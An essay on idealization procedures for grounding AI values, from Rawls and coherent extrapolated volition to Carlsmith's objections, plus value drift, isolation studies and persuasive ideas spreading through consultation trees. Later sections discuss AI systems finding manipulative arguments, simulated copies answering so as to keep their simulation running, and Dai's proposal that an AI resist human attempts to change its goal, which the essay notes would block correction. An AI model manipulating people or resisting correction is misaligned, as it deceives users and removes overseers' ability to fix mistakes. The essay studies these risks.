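People were often hurried, tired or misinformed when they wrote the text that language models learn from, and a model that imitates them inherits those limits. To remove the limits from the standard, some philosophers and AI researchers would ask what a person would answer with better information, more time or a better brain. An idealization procedure is a hypothetical process of this kind whose output counts as the person's better judgment. These procedures range from mild ones, whose conditions an ordinary person can meet on a good day, to ambitious ones that require centuries of thought by a being that has never existed.

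### Rawls's considered judgments

A mild version comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. In 1971 he wanted to find principles of justice that fit people's firmest moral convictions, so he had to say which convictions count. His "considered judgments" (unrelated to Christiano's oracle) are the ones in which people's moral capacities are most likely to show without distortion. He sets aside judgments that people make without confidence, without knowing the facts, at the height of emotion or with something to gain (Kauppinen and Hirvelä 2022, *Reflective Equilibrium*). In a 1951 paper he had been stricter, also requiring that the judge be safe from any consequences of the verdict and reach the same verdict on other occasions. But normal intelligence was enough, since Rawls didn't think that only brilliant people have moral insight.

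The person starts from these judgments and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises one or the other until all the principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä give the example of Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes the American economic system is unjust, but sets this belief aside because it may come from envy of the superrich. She also believes that hard work deserves a reward, that people's economic choices deserve respect, and that determinism rules out moral responsibility. Her belief about determinism is in tension with her belief about hard work. She trusts her ethical beliefs more than her metaphysical ones, so she settles on a theory close to Rawls's and adjusts a few of her judgments to match it.

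Oona could instead have given up her beliefs about desert and economic freedom, kept her view of responsibility, and adopted a broadly utilitarian theory. Kauppinen and Hirvelä agree that this would also have been coherent. Rawls's conditions determine which judgments she starts from, but not how much each should count when they conflict. Kauppinen and Hirvelä's schema also generates 256 versions of the method, as many as eight independent two-way choices would give. One of the choices is whether the person decides what counts as a distorting influence or whether that is a matter of fact.

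### Ideal advisors

The philosopher Peter Railton removed more limits in 1986 by identifying a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. In one of his examples, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete knowledge of his body and circumstances, would want him to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

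Railton's advisor has full and vivid information, makes no errors in reasoning and always chooses effective means to an end. Railton asks what this advisor would want the ordinary person to want, because the two have different needs. For example, Lonnie's advisor, Lonnie-Plus, doesn't need a doctor's diagnosis because he already knows what the doctor would find, but he would want Lonnie to get one.

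Theories of this kind appeal to AI researchers because people can't write down their values precisely enough for a machine to pursue them. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended them for machine ethics for that reason in 2012.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied a similar idea to all of humanity. The essay begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. The gap between decision and volition is small here, but becomes enormous if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is what program a powerful AI should run. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible Freds would probably write different programs.

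Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligent AI should start from what people would want under four conditions.

- They knew more.
- They thought faster, which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking smarter with more neurons or computing power.
- They were more the people they wished they were. If Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his plan once the hatred faded, then killing Steve isn't part of his volition.
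- They had "grown up farther together", since Yudkowsky didn't want to extrapolate someone who makes every decision alone in a padded cell.

The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and Yudkowsky defined three quantities that should make it hesitate. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At long distance, the person wouldn't be able to understand it.

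All three weaken the case for doing something more than they weaken the case for preventing something. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. He thinks an AI shouldn't push people to fill their lives with cheesecake on this evidence, but probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

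Within days Yudkowsky had made the detailed rules about agreement optional, because they might make the starting procedure too hard to replace. He planned for it to be replaced, and its first job would be to find out what procedure people would prefer. The programmers would therefore only have to get it right enough to find a better one.

### Indirect normativity

In his essay, Yudkowsky calls the extrapolation "something complicated". Christiano (2012) tried to define it precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things.

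Christiano's design has two parts, which a reply in *What is paul-boxing?* describes. First, designers record what goes into and comes out of one person, and adopt the simplest model that fits the record. Then they define a favorable hypothetical environment in which the modelled person reflects for a very long time with vast computing power. The person could run copies of themselves, or build better thinkers and consult those. Whatever values they finally settle on become the AI's goal. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world w in the same spirit:

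U(w) = how good the person would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection

The AI should then choose the action a that makes the expected value of U(w), given that it does a, as large as possible.

Nobody could calculate U directly. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critique of the design, compares it to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but would take far too long to compute. An AI might still work out a good deal about U. It could infer that centuries of reflection are unlikely to end in approval of killing everyone, and it could learn more by watching people or asking them. Some early readers of the proposal worried that an AI might use enormous resources trying to compute the answer exactly. Others asked how anyone could know that an ordinary intelligent adult is above the threshold for using such help well, a doubt that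 also applies to HCH.

Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, the design was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restriction. He didn't consider it an adequate way to control AI.

### Environments and strategies

A distinction from Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* makes the four standards easier to compare. A reflection procedure has an environment, which is the set of options open to the person, and a strategy, which is how the person uses them. Gloor's favorite environment is a comfortable place, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI to answer questions and a virtual reality for running experiments on copies of oneself. A person there could find out what they would value if they had read the same philosophers in a different order. But the environment doesn't determine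 whether they run that experiment or what they make of the result.

Strategies for reflection range from conservative to open-minded. At the conservative end, a person protects certain convictions from the start and reflects only on the rest. At the open-minded end, they learn as much as they can before committing to anything, though they have to commit eventually or the procedure never produces an answer.

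| Standard | Environment | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Ordinary life, without strong emotion or personal stakes | Adjust principles and judgments until they fit; the weights are open |
| Railton | Full and vivid information | Reason without error; how to settle conflicts between desires is open |
| Yudkowsky | More knowledge, faster thought, other people | Follow people's wish to be better; the procedure may replace itself |
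| Christiano, 2012 | A favorable setting with vast time and computing power | Up to the modelled person |

Five of the seven deliberation conditions (time, aids, company, delegation and setting) belong to the environment. The strategy depends on the person and on any instructions they receive. Removing every limit on the environment therefore does nothing to specify the strategy. Gloor classifies HCH the same way, treating the people in boxes and their equipment as the environment and what those people do with a question as the strategy.

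Even with unlimited time, a designer must still decide what the environment should contain. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether Christiano's modelled person should ever get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out, but people may care about others' suffering partly because they have been hungry themselves. A designer could compromise by letting the person get hungry but not make decisions until they have eaten. Each of these choices is an ethical judgment, though it looks like a technical detail, and each could lead to a different result after hundreds of years of reflection.

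Another example from Gloor is that many idealized environments pause the outside world, so nobody is starving or in danger while the person thinks. Many people formed their strongest moral commitments because something was urgent. Without emergencies, the same people might care more about designing a splendid future than about relieving suffering, and it isn't obvious which priority is distorted.

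### Carlsmith's objection

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the main difficulty in 2021. He was criticizing the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value, which had been something like his own best guess.

1. People have no separately readable values. A robot might have a slot in its program that contains "maximize paperclips", and an engineer could make it smarter while checking that the slot stays the same. A person has a tangle of desires, beliefs and habits, with no slot.
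2. So nobody can test an idealization procedure by checking whether it preserved the person's values. On the view in question, the person's values simply are what comes out.
3. Different procedures would turn the same person into beings with different values.
4. Picking out the right procedure therefore requires a standard for judging procedures.
5. Nobody has such a standard independently of the attitudes that the procedure is meant to sort out.
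6. So idealization doesn't supply a single authoritative answer about what a person should value.

The third step matters only if procedures that seem respectable disagree, since allowing procedures such as a blow to the head would make it trivially true. Carlsmith offers a case in which respectable procedures might disagree. A certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors in logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He fears that it would corrupt him, though after reading it he would say that it had helped him see the truth. If full information includes the contents of every book, his idealized self has read the novel and is an egoist, but if the novel is a kind of brainwashing, his idealized self should avoid it.

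Carlsmith also tries to picture a fully informed version of himself. It would need far more memory than a human brain can hold, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", whose brain is the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something that ordinary Joe has no concepts for. It probably isn't conscious. Galaxy Joe suggests it is a bit like happiness, and mentions abstract jazz.

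Ordinary Joe can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously serious mistake. Perhaps galaxy Joe sees something precious that Joe can't, or perhaps he has become an alien who started out human. Yudkowsky would say there is a very long distance between the two Joes, and would be slow to act on galaxy Joe's advice. But even if Joe is just as cautious, he still won't know whether the advice is right.

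### Looking for a standard

Two of the three sources Carlsmith considers for a standard for choosing procedures are the world itself and the person's current attitudes. On the first, full information might be the right condition regardless of anyone's preferences. On the second, the right procedure is the one the person already favors. But people are often torn about how to reflect as well as about what to value, and although this standard sounds respectful, it makes their present view of reflection immune to criticism. Some people would happily choose a procedure that locked in their current beliefs before they had learned much.

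The remaining option is to use the procedure the person's idealized self would choose, but this is circular. Carlsmith compares it to telling a group that can't agree on how to vote to settle it by voting in the best way. Requiring that the person endorse the procedure after going through it barely helps. Someone turned into a paperclip maximizer would probably be glad to have gone through the procedure, because they would now want paperclips.

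Even idealized deliberation raises the question of how much time to allow. Suppose that a person's values are whatever ten copies of them would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking each step for a further thousand. Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or checkers for the checkers. Any finite limit looks arbitrary. Without a limit, the procedure needs some other rule for when to stop, and that rule could affect the answer as much as a time budget would.

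### What full information would involve

Of the three, full information is the most plausibly independent of anyone's values. But David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the mid-1990s that a fully informed person may not be possible.

Sobel considered the idea that someone who knew from the inside what every possible life was like could rank them. But not knowing other ways of life well is part of what some lives are like, including those of many Amish people. An advisor who has already lived as a stockbroker can't experience an Amish life in that way. If the advisor forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, they would have verdicts from different points of view and would still need a way to weigh them.

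In Rosati's version, nobody with a single personality can fully appreciate every life, because a shy person and a bold one notice and enjoy different things. Someone whose personality was expanded enough to do so might become a person whose wishes the original person has no reason to follow.

A defender can require the advisor to know only the relevant facts. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need to have lived as a stockbroker to know that milk is a bad idea, because few facts are relevant to a choice between two drinks. This seems right, and it covers many everyday decisions. It works less well for a choice between careers, or between possible futures for humanity, because which facts are relevant depends on what matters, and the advisor was supposed to settle what matters.

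### Why idealize at all?

In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that nothing is valuable until someone values it should care about ideal conditions. If you want to know the time, you trust someone with a working watch over someone without one, because there is a correct time and the watch tracks it. On this view of value, there is no independent fact for a calm, well-informed person to track, so it is unclear why their wishes should outrank those of the same person when angry and confused.

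The most convincing answer appeals to mistakes of fact. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, without knowing that it is an unconscious robot. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. Alfred's own concern for creatures with feelings is enough to explain why his informed attitude is better, so the idealizer doesn't need to appeal to an independent fact about value.

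Harriet, another of Carlsmith's examples, is a harder case. She wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. She has made no factual mistake, and more information wouldn't tell her which desire to give up. Most people would side with the wish to be kinder, but that choice relies on a moral view that the procedure was meant to produce. Enoch's question therefore has a good answer for knowledge and a much weaker one for calm, empathy or consistency.

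### What would an enlarged brain say?

Saul Kripke raised a more basic doubt in 1982, in a book about Wittgenstein and the meaning of words. He asked what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus", and not a strange function that he called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

If the person has never added a number as large as 57, every answer they have given fits both functions. One defense is that they are also disposed to give sums for larger numbers. Some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, so this defense depends on what the person would say with a much bigger brain and a much longer life.

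Kripke replied that nobody has any idea what would happen to a person whose skull had been stuffed with extra brain matter. The person might go insane, or might start to answer by a rule like quus. The defender could stipulate that the enlarged brain goes on adding correctly, but that assumes the person meant addition all along, which is what the defender had to show.

Anyone who appeals to galaxy Joe faces the same choice. They can leave his development open, in which case they can't say what he would value, or they can specify that he keeps Joe's values as he grows, which requires already knowing those values.

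Jerry Fodor defended idealization against Kripke by pointing out that scientists rely on the ideal gas law without knowing what would happen if molecules really took up no space. The comparison is only partly fair, because physicists can measure real gases behaving increasingly like the ideal one as the pressure falls. In experiments on moral questions, people have mostly been given a few extra minutes, and their verdicts hardly changed. There is no trend to extrapolate to a thousand years of deliberation or to a vastly larger brain.

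### Hidden values and convergence

One could resist Carlsmith's argument by holding that values can be definite without being readable. Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* describes a person's morality as a compact specification that unfolds, and compares it to a six-state Turing machine (a very simple model of a computer) that writes more than 10¹⁴³⁹ symbols before it halts. Nobody could guess that number by looking at the machine, but the machine determines it. In the same way, Bob's morality could determine a definite answer about abortion that Bob gets wrong.

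The comparison helps only if people, like the machine, have one rule that determines what happens next. Carlsmith doubts that they do, because Bob's choice of reflection method may depend on the weather, his breakfast or the order in which he read certain books. *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* tries to derive such a rule from the brain's own decision algorithm. It defines a brain's rational utility function as the one this algorithm would arrive at by making more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value. A reader raised the same objection as Carlsmith, asking how anyone could identify a distortion without first knowing the values. Another reader, commenting on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, suspected that people's deepest norms leave most of their moral views undetermined, and that their surroundings and competition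 for status determine much of what those norms leave open.

Perhaps all reasonable deliberation procedures reach the same conclusions, in which case their details don't matter and most of the objections lose their force. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the best values to a beacon so bright that any traveler would eventually notice it, but it doesn't endorse staking the future on this.

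It is not enough, however, for a person's views to settle eventually, since they might settle differently in another run. In a standard example from probability, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this forever. The share of red balls settles to a fixed value with probability 1, but that value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Reflection could work like this if every argument a person accepts makes them a little readier to accept the next one of its kind. Gloor mentions a similar possibility, in which people grow more attached to their principles each time they bring their views into balance. Each run would end in firm convictions, and someone who saw only one run would have no reason to suspect that the others had ended in different ones.

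Gloor calls a person's values under-defined when nothing about the person picks out one set of values as theirs, and thinks many people's values are like this to some degree. Some questions about what such a person values can still have clear answers, just as some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair makes the difference. Carlsmith grants that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to fill the universe with helium or spend its resources on torturing cats. A designer could have an AI rule out what nearly every reasonable deliberation procedure would lead the person to condemn, do what nearly every one would lead them to approve, and leave the rest alone or ask. This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from spread. Someone still has to decide which procedures are reasonable, but even people who disagree a good deal about that should get the same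 answer on torturing cats.

Carlsmith responds by treating idealized selves as advisors whom a person may choose to follow. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect other people. He trusts the ghost partly because it isn't much smarter than he is. When he imagines a whole civilization of ghosts that alter their minds and build galaxy brains, he is inclined to defer to them early on, but less and less as they become harder to understand. If other people react similarly, removing more limits doesn't always make a better standard, because past some point it produces answers that the person has no reason of their own to accept.

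Gloor concludes that someone with no settled view on a question has little to lose by leaving it to a long reflection, while someone with a firm conviction and a good grasp of the alternatives could lose something they care about. One reader objected that nobody's grasp is good enough yet, given how confused people are about matters such as consciousness, and asked how it could be safe to form convictions. Gloor answered that a conviction is only a strong expectation of not changing one's mind, which leaves room for new arguments. Leaving everything to a reflection procedure is not a safe alternative, because setting one up also takes dozens of judgment calls, and people have less experience with those than with ordinary moral questions.

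### Being close enough

In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Carlsmith asks for much less than a complete account of anyone's idealized values. AI systems will meet cases that human concepts don't clearly cover, and something has to determine how they extend those concepts. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls a plainer form of this problem concept extrapolation. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives two examples: extending the concept of mass to special relativity, and deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

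Ethical concepts are harder because questions such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments may have no objectively correct answer. People can still want an AI to settle these questions in a way they would endorse on reflection, even if they couldn't describe it themselves. Carlsmith calls this human-like philosophy. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable of it, since they will know how people would extend a concept. He sees the main challenge as getting them to do it when they could reason in some other way.

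The phrase "endorse on reflection" again raises the problem of choosing a procedure. Carlsmith answers that the AI's concepts and methods need not match ours exactly. He imagines an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, "schmonesty", which it extends by a slightly inhuman method, "schmilosophy". Together, the two need only produce acceptable behavior in the situations the AI actually meets, just as two people with somewhat different ideas of honesty can both be honest in the situations that matter.

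This is more plausible for several reasons. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to classify killing everyone as unacceptable, and it can often ask when it is unsure. Borderline cases, such as whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, also tend to matter less. An AI that simply stays honest, without trying to be as honest as possible, is less likely to stretch the concept to strange cases. The standard is still demanding because an AI will meet new situations, and two systems that agree on every familiar case can disagree on new ones, as the two lecture-rating systems did.

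Carlsmith's hardest example is manipulation. Brainwashing clearly counts, but people disagree about emotional rhetoric. An AI that can predict someone's response to each possible sentence will face far stranger cases. For example, it may know that the person will answer A to one wording of a question and B to another. Asking the person which wording is fair doesn't help, because the AI has to word that question too. Carlsmith suggests leaving other delicate problems, such as how to govern space colonization, until safe AI systems can help people work on them. He doubts that manipulation can wait, because those systems would already be able to manipulate the people they were helping.

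## How people may drift in long or strange deliberation

A person's judgment can also change for the worse when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Drift is an unpredicted change in someone's judgment or values during deliberation, and it may not be an improvement. If a designer treats the person's final answer as correct, any drift becomes part of the human standard.

Learning is often as unpredictable as drift, since anyone who could say exactly what they would learn would already know it. Suppose Nadia spends three years alone deciding how a charity should spend its money. At first she wants to pay for clinics, but she ends up wanting to spend everything on reducing the suffering of insects, because there are so many of them. Nobody can find a factual mistake in her reasoning. One observer thinks she followed a good argument further than most people dare to. Another thinks that three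 years without seeing a sick child weakened her concern for people. They may agree about everything that happened to Nadia and still disagree about whether she learned or drifted, because they give different weight to insects and children.

Some checks can narrow the disagreement. If Nadia changed her mind because of a false figure, correcting the figure should change it back. If she reaches the same view with friends around her, or after reading the same books in a different order, then loneliness and reading order probably weren't responsible. But these checks aren't conclusive, because she might have the same weakness every time she deliberates, or think of a good argument only once.

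People could drift because they face questions unlike any they have faced before, come to believe a wrong idea and spread it, are affected by isolation or by knowing they are simulated, or change in small ways that add up.

### Questions from outside ordinary life

Christiano rejected random training questions because nearly all of them would be meaningless, but the rare meaningful ones are also a problem. He thought someone who flipped 100,000 coins and found that the results spelled out a meaningful question about the methodology of science might correctly infer that something fishy was going on. He hoped they would still behave sensibly, but thought this would be hard to predict and essentially impossible to test.

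A rough calculation shows how fishy it would be for coin flips to spell out a question. At eight flips per character, 100,000 flips give a question 12,500 characters long. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so about 2¹²⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible results would read as English, and fair coins would produce one of these with a probability of about 2⁻⁸⁷⁵⁰⁰. Someone who initially thought there was a one-in-a-trillion chance that the coins were rigged should now be almost certain that they were. They would probably start to wonder who wrote the question and whether the room was real, and those thoughts could change their answer.

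Christiano's proposal to train on questions people ask while they work removes the suspicious coins, but a question can also be strange because of its subject. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai argued that people may handle such questions badly for the same reason that trained models do. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. An AI system could give people so much power, or put them in such novel situations, that their moral development couldn't keep up and their values produced essentially random answers. Even a system that sincerely tried to find out what people most wanted could in effect be searching for adversarial examples.

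Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, but asked what the comparison with machine learning added, since the remedies seemed quite different. Dai answered that it had made the problem seem larger. Dai had previously pictured something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases, but now thought that people might behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly outside it.

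Rohin Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it looked. Image-recognition networks fail on pictures almost identical to ones they handle well, whereas explicit human reasoning has worked far outside the environment in which people evolved. This is a good reply for subjects such as physics, where experiments expose mistakes, but it is less reassuring about values, because no experiment would show Nadia that she had gone wrong.

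### Reflection as a safeguard or a hazard

Dai had described moral and philosophical reflection as one of the safety mechanisms built into people. Vladimir Slepnev, who comments as cousin_it, disagreed. He thought reflection leads people in different and dangerous directions, and instincts keep them safe. For example, someone's grand theory of society may imply that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, but they feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

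Dai replied with a case in which instinct gives little guidance. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut the game down? Does it matter if they save it first but never plan to resume it? What if identical creatures live in another copy of the game on the same computer? Leaving the game running isn't a safe default, because it may use resources that could have done more good elsewhere.

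Both examples are convincing. Dai later suggested that instinct and reasoning should check each other. When the two disagree, a person at least feels confused, which is a reason to slow down. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai offered Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as possible examples of people exploiting these weaknesses in others. An AI system that searched for such weaknesses would probably find more.

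Dai has not become more optimistic. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai's November 2025 list of neglected problems, still includes dangers from people in unfamiliar conditions. For example, power granted by AI, such as control of future space colonies, could corrupt human values or reveal that they were bad all along. In a discussion with readers of the list, Dai wrote that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems Dai had raised with iterated amplification and had proposed solutions, but that Dai wasn't convinced they worked. Dai would prefer to pause AI development until people are smarter and understand philosophical reasoning much better.

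### Persuasive ideas that spread

Someone who thinks for long enough, or has enough helpers, will meet far more arguments than anyone does in an ordinary life. Some will be wrong but extremely persuasive. Being persuaded is evidence for a conclusion only if it happens more often when the conclusion is true:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(persuaded | true) / P(persuaded | false)

Suppose ordinary arguments persuade 60% of careful readers when their conclusions are true and 20% when they are false. A reader who finds one persuasive should triple their odds on its conclusion. Now suppose an AI system searches through millions of arguments and can find one for either side that persuades 95% of readers. Readers are then equally likely to be persuaded whether the conclusion is true or false, so being persuaded is no evidence for it, although it may feel the same to the reader.

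An experience could change people's values, just as an argument could. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor imagines a candy so delicious that many people would give up all their other values to eat more of it. To them, the change might feel like becoming convinced of a morality centered on candy.

Christiano describes the extreme case of an idea that spreads, in which an answer, V, leads everyone who reads it to reply with V. He thinks less extreme answers with surprising effects become more plausible when people search through huge numbers of possibilities or when questions depend on one another circularly. Such an answer could spread even if readers didn't repeat it exactly.

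How far an idea spreads depends on its readers. Suppose everyone in a tree of consultations asks b sub-questions, and each reply containing the idea has a probability p of leading the reader to repeat it. While the idea is rare, the share f of answers that contain it changes from one level to the next as

f′ ≈ b × p × f

Suppose a tree has ten levels and ten sub-questions per person, and one in a million copies at the bottom comes up with the idea. If p is 5%, the share of copies with the idea halves at each level, and the final answer has about a two-in-a-billion chance of containing it. If p is 50%, the share grows about fivefold per level until the idea is common, and the final answer contains it about 80% of the time. The tipping point is a p of 10%, or 1% with 100 sub-questions per person, so giving people more helpers also makes the tree more vulnerable.

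### Isolation and knowledge of being simulated

Gloor points out that years alone in an ideal thinking environment could make a person lonely and bored, while any companions would influence their conclusions. A person might break down, impulsively settle on some values just to finish, or spend centuries in pleasant simulations and forget why they came. Removing competition for status and resources might make their thinking more careful, but it might also remove a safeguard, since people who have to get by among others may be less likely to adopt values they could never live by.

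People in these schemes may also realize that they aren't the original person. In a tree of 1,111,111,111 consultations, all but one of the people answering are imitations. Slepnev pointed out that an idealized person might conclude that they are probably in a simulation and act differently. Dai added that a selfish person might then look after their simulated self instead of the real person they are supposed to represent. For example, they might write whatever answer seemed most likely to keep the simulation running.

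Psychologists have studied isolation and monotony, though nobody has studied people who have good reason to believe they are copies. At McGill University in the early 1950s, Bexton, Heron and Scott paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small, lighted room, wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. Few stayed more than two or three days. Many had trouble concentrating, and some hallucinated shapes or whole scenes. The group also played recorded talks arguing that ghosts and telepathy are real to isolated students, whose attitudes shifted more than those of students who heard the talks under ordinary conditions. Some of the isolated students later borrowed library books on psychical research.

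This last result is unusually relevant because it suggests that monotony can make people easier to persuade of something false. But participants' expectations may explain some of the effects found in isolation experiments. In 1964, Orne and Scheibe had 20 men each spend four hours in an ordinary, well-lit room. Half signed a release form and received a "panic button", while the other half were told that they were a comparison group. The men with the panic button showed more of the symptoms associated with sensory deprivation, though the room was the same. Both a deliberation and what people hear about it beforehand may therefore affect them.

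In Mars-500, a simulated journey to Mars, three Russians, two western Europeans and one Chinese man lived in a sealed facility in Moscow for 520 days (*Wireless Monitoring of Changes in Crew Relations during Long-Duration Mission Simulation*). For *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (2014), Basner, Dinges and colleagues tracked the six men's activity with wrist monitors and tested them every week. The men were all healthy and carefully chosen, and they shared the same 550 cubic metres and the same routine, but they reacted very differently. One man reported depressive symptoms in 93% of the weeks. Two men accounted for 85% of the conflicts that the crew reported, and one of these two developed lasting insomnia and often did badly on tests of alertness. Another two showed no disturbance or distress.

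Wang, Jing and colleagues (2014), in *During the Long Way to Mars*, came closer to measuring changes in judgment. The crew rated emotional pictures during the mission, and their ratings of unpleasant ones shifted over time. This may partly be because the men got used to the test, and finding a picture less unpleasant is very different from changing one's view of justice.

A shorter study would have missed some of the effects. According to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, which compares several confinement experiments, a 105-day pilot for Mars-500 did not change the crew's reported stress or sleep patterns. Moderate insulin resistance appeared only in the second half of the full mission. Nobody knows whether changes in judgment can also take a year to appear, but seeing none in the first hundred days wouldn't rule it out.

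Studies of Antarctic winters have larger samples. Palinkas and colleagues interviewed 313 people who had spent a winter at American research stations and reported in 2004 that about one in eight met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder, often a mood or sleep disorder. But many people come back from polar expeditions feeling more capable and self-reliant. Some observers would call that change drift and others would call it learning, as with Nadia.

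All this evidence comes from much milder conditions than the ones that worry Dai. A thousand years is about 700 times as long as Mars-500. Its crew had a date for going home, one another's company and instructions from mission control, and they weren't trying to settle what is valuable. The studies show that confinement can disturb mood, sleep and attention within months, and perhaps make people more persuadable within days. We can't tell from them where someone's values would end up after centuries, or how thousands of copies of one person would change one another's beliefs.

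### Small changes that add up

A person's outlook can drift through daily changes too small to notice, even without a strange question or a breakdown. Suppose a person notices a change only if it is at least one unit in a day, and their outlook changes by 0.01 units a day. Over n days, changes in random directions typically add up to about 0.01√n units, and changes in a constant direction add up to 0.01n. After a century, or about 36,500 days, the person has moved about 1.9 units in the first case and 365 in the second, without noticing a change on any day.

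Drift is more dangerous when it keeps going in one direction, and a flaw in people's surroundings could cause this. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, describes a hypothetical case in which people breathe air with a slightly altered composition or pressure. They have no obvious problem, but their thinking slowly goes wrong. If this happens slowly enough, an outside observer may never be able to tell, because by the time there are consequences, they are too subtle and too far from ordinary experience to look clearly wrong.

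### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest way to limit drift is to keep consultations short. Someone who works for only a day doesn't have years in which to become strange, and the next copy starts fresh. But the notes and messages that copies pass on can drift even if no individual does. The hundredth person in a relay may inherit 99 people's conclusions and have no time to question them. Short sessions also restrict the scheme to problems that people can divide into short tasks, and they give each reader less time to find flaws in a persuasive answer.

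Designers can also have people check one another, though copies of one person share most of their weaknesses. Shah noted that a picture altered to fool one neural network tends to fool others with different designs, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. Whatever fools one person would presumably be even more likely to fool identical copies of that person. A varied group would be harder to fool, but the designer would have to decide whose answer counts when members disagree.

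Choosing a prudent person might help too. They could leave a suspicious message unread, take breaks and refuse to act on an argument with an appalling conclusion. But they would also reject some good arguments. Many people who considered themselves sensible once found the idea of women voting absurd. A prudent person's record also comes from ordinary life, where they had instincts about which choice was cautious. In Dai's game with the sentient creatures, it isn't clear which choice is cautious.

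Dai proposed simulating a person in detail and keeping their surroundings familiar. The person would live alongside other people in a safe, supportive virtual environment that powerful outsiders couldn't reach. Nobody can run such a simulation yet, so the AI system would learn from real people for now, while treating the simulated people's eventual conclusions as its real goal. If real people later became corrupted, the system could stop relying on them.

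Shah worried that people who had led sheltered lives would be poor judges of harsher ones. He gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he underwent it himself. Christiano replied that the simulated people could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgment, and Shah accepted that they could wait until they were ready for it. But their surroundings would become less familiar as they chose more of these experiences.

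A more serious drawback is that the system would also have to protect its goal from real people. Dai wrote that it should resist any attempt by them to change that goal, since they might already be corrupted in a way it couldn't detect. But if the designers had made a mistake, this resistance would stop anyone from correcting it. Dai also argued that cutting people off from outside influence would defend them against manipulation but would be very bad for their moral development, because nobody knows how to separate manipulation from useful discussion.

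### Delegating in stages

ARC's report suggests asking a person to judge only the next day or so, never anything far beyond their experience. The person compares possible versions of themselves tomorrow, and an AI system answers factual questions about each, such as whether they ate and whether anyone hurt them. They would probably prefer a version who ate to one who missed a meal. The version they choose then picks a version for the following day, and so on. At each stage, the person can also choose someone else if they think that person would decide more wisely. After many stages, the people in the chain may understand questions that the first person couldn't. The AI system chooses its present action by predicting how much the final person would like it.

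The system doesn't need to know in detail what a person will think at the end of deliberation, because it mainly has to keep people safe and gain resources and influence that they can use once they have worked out what they want. This assumes that the system can protect people while gaining resources and influence, and that people are willing to wait for the answers.

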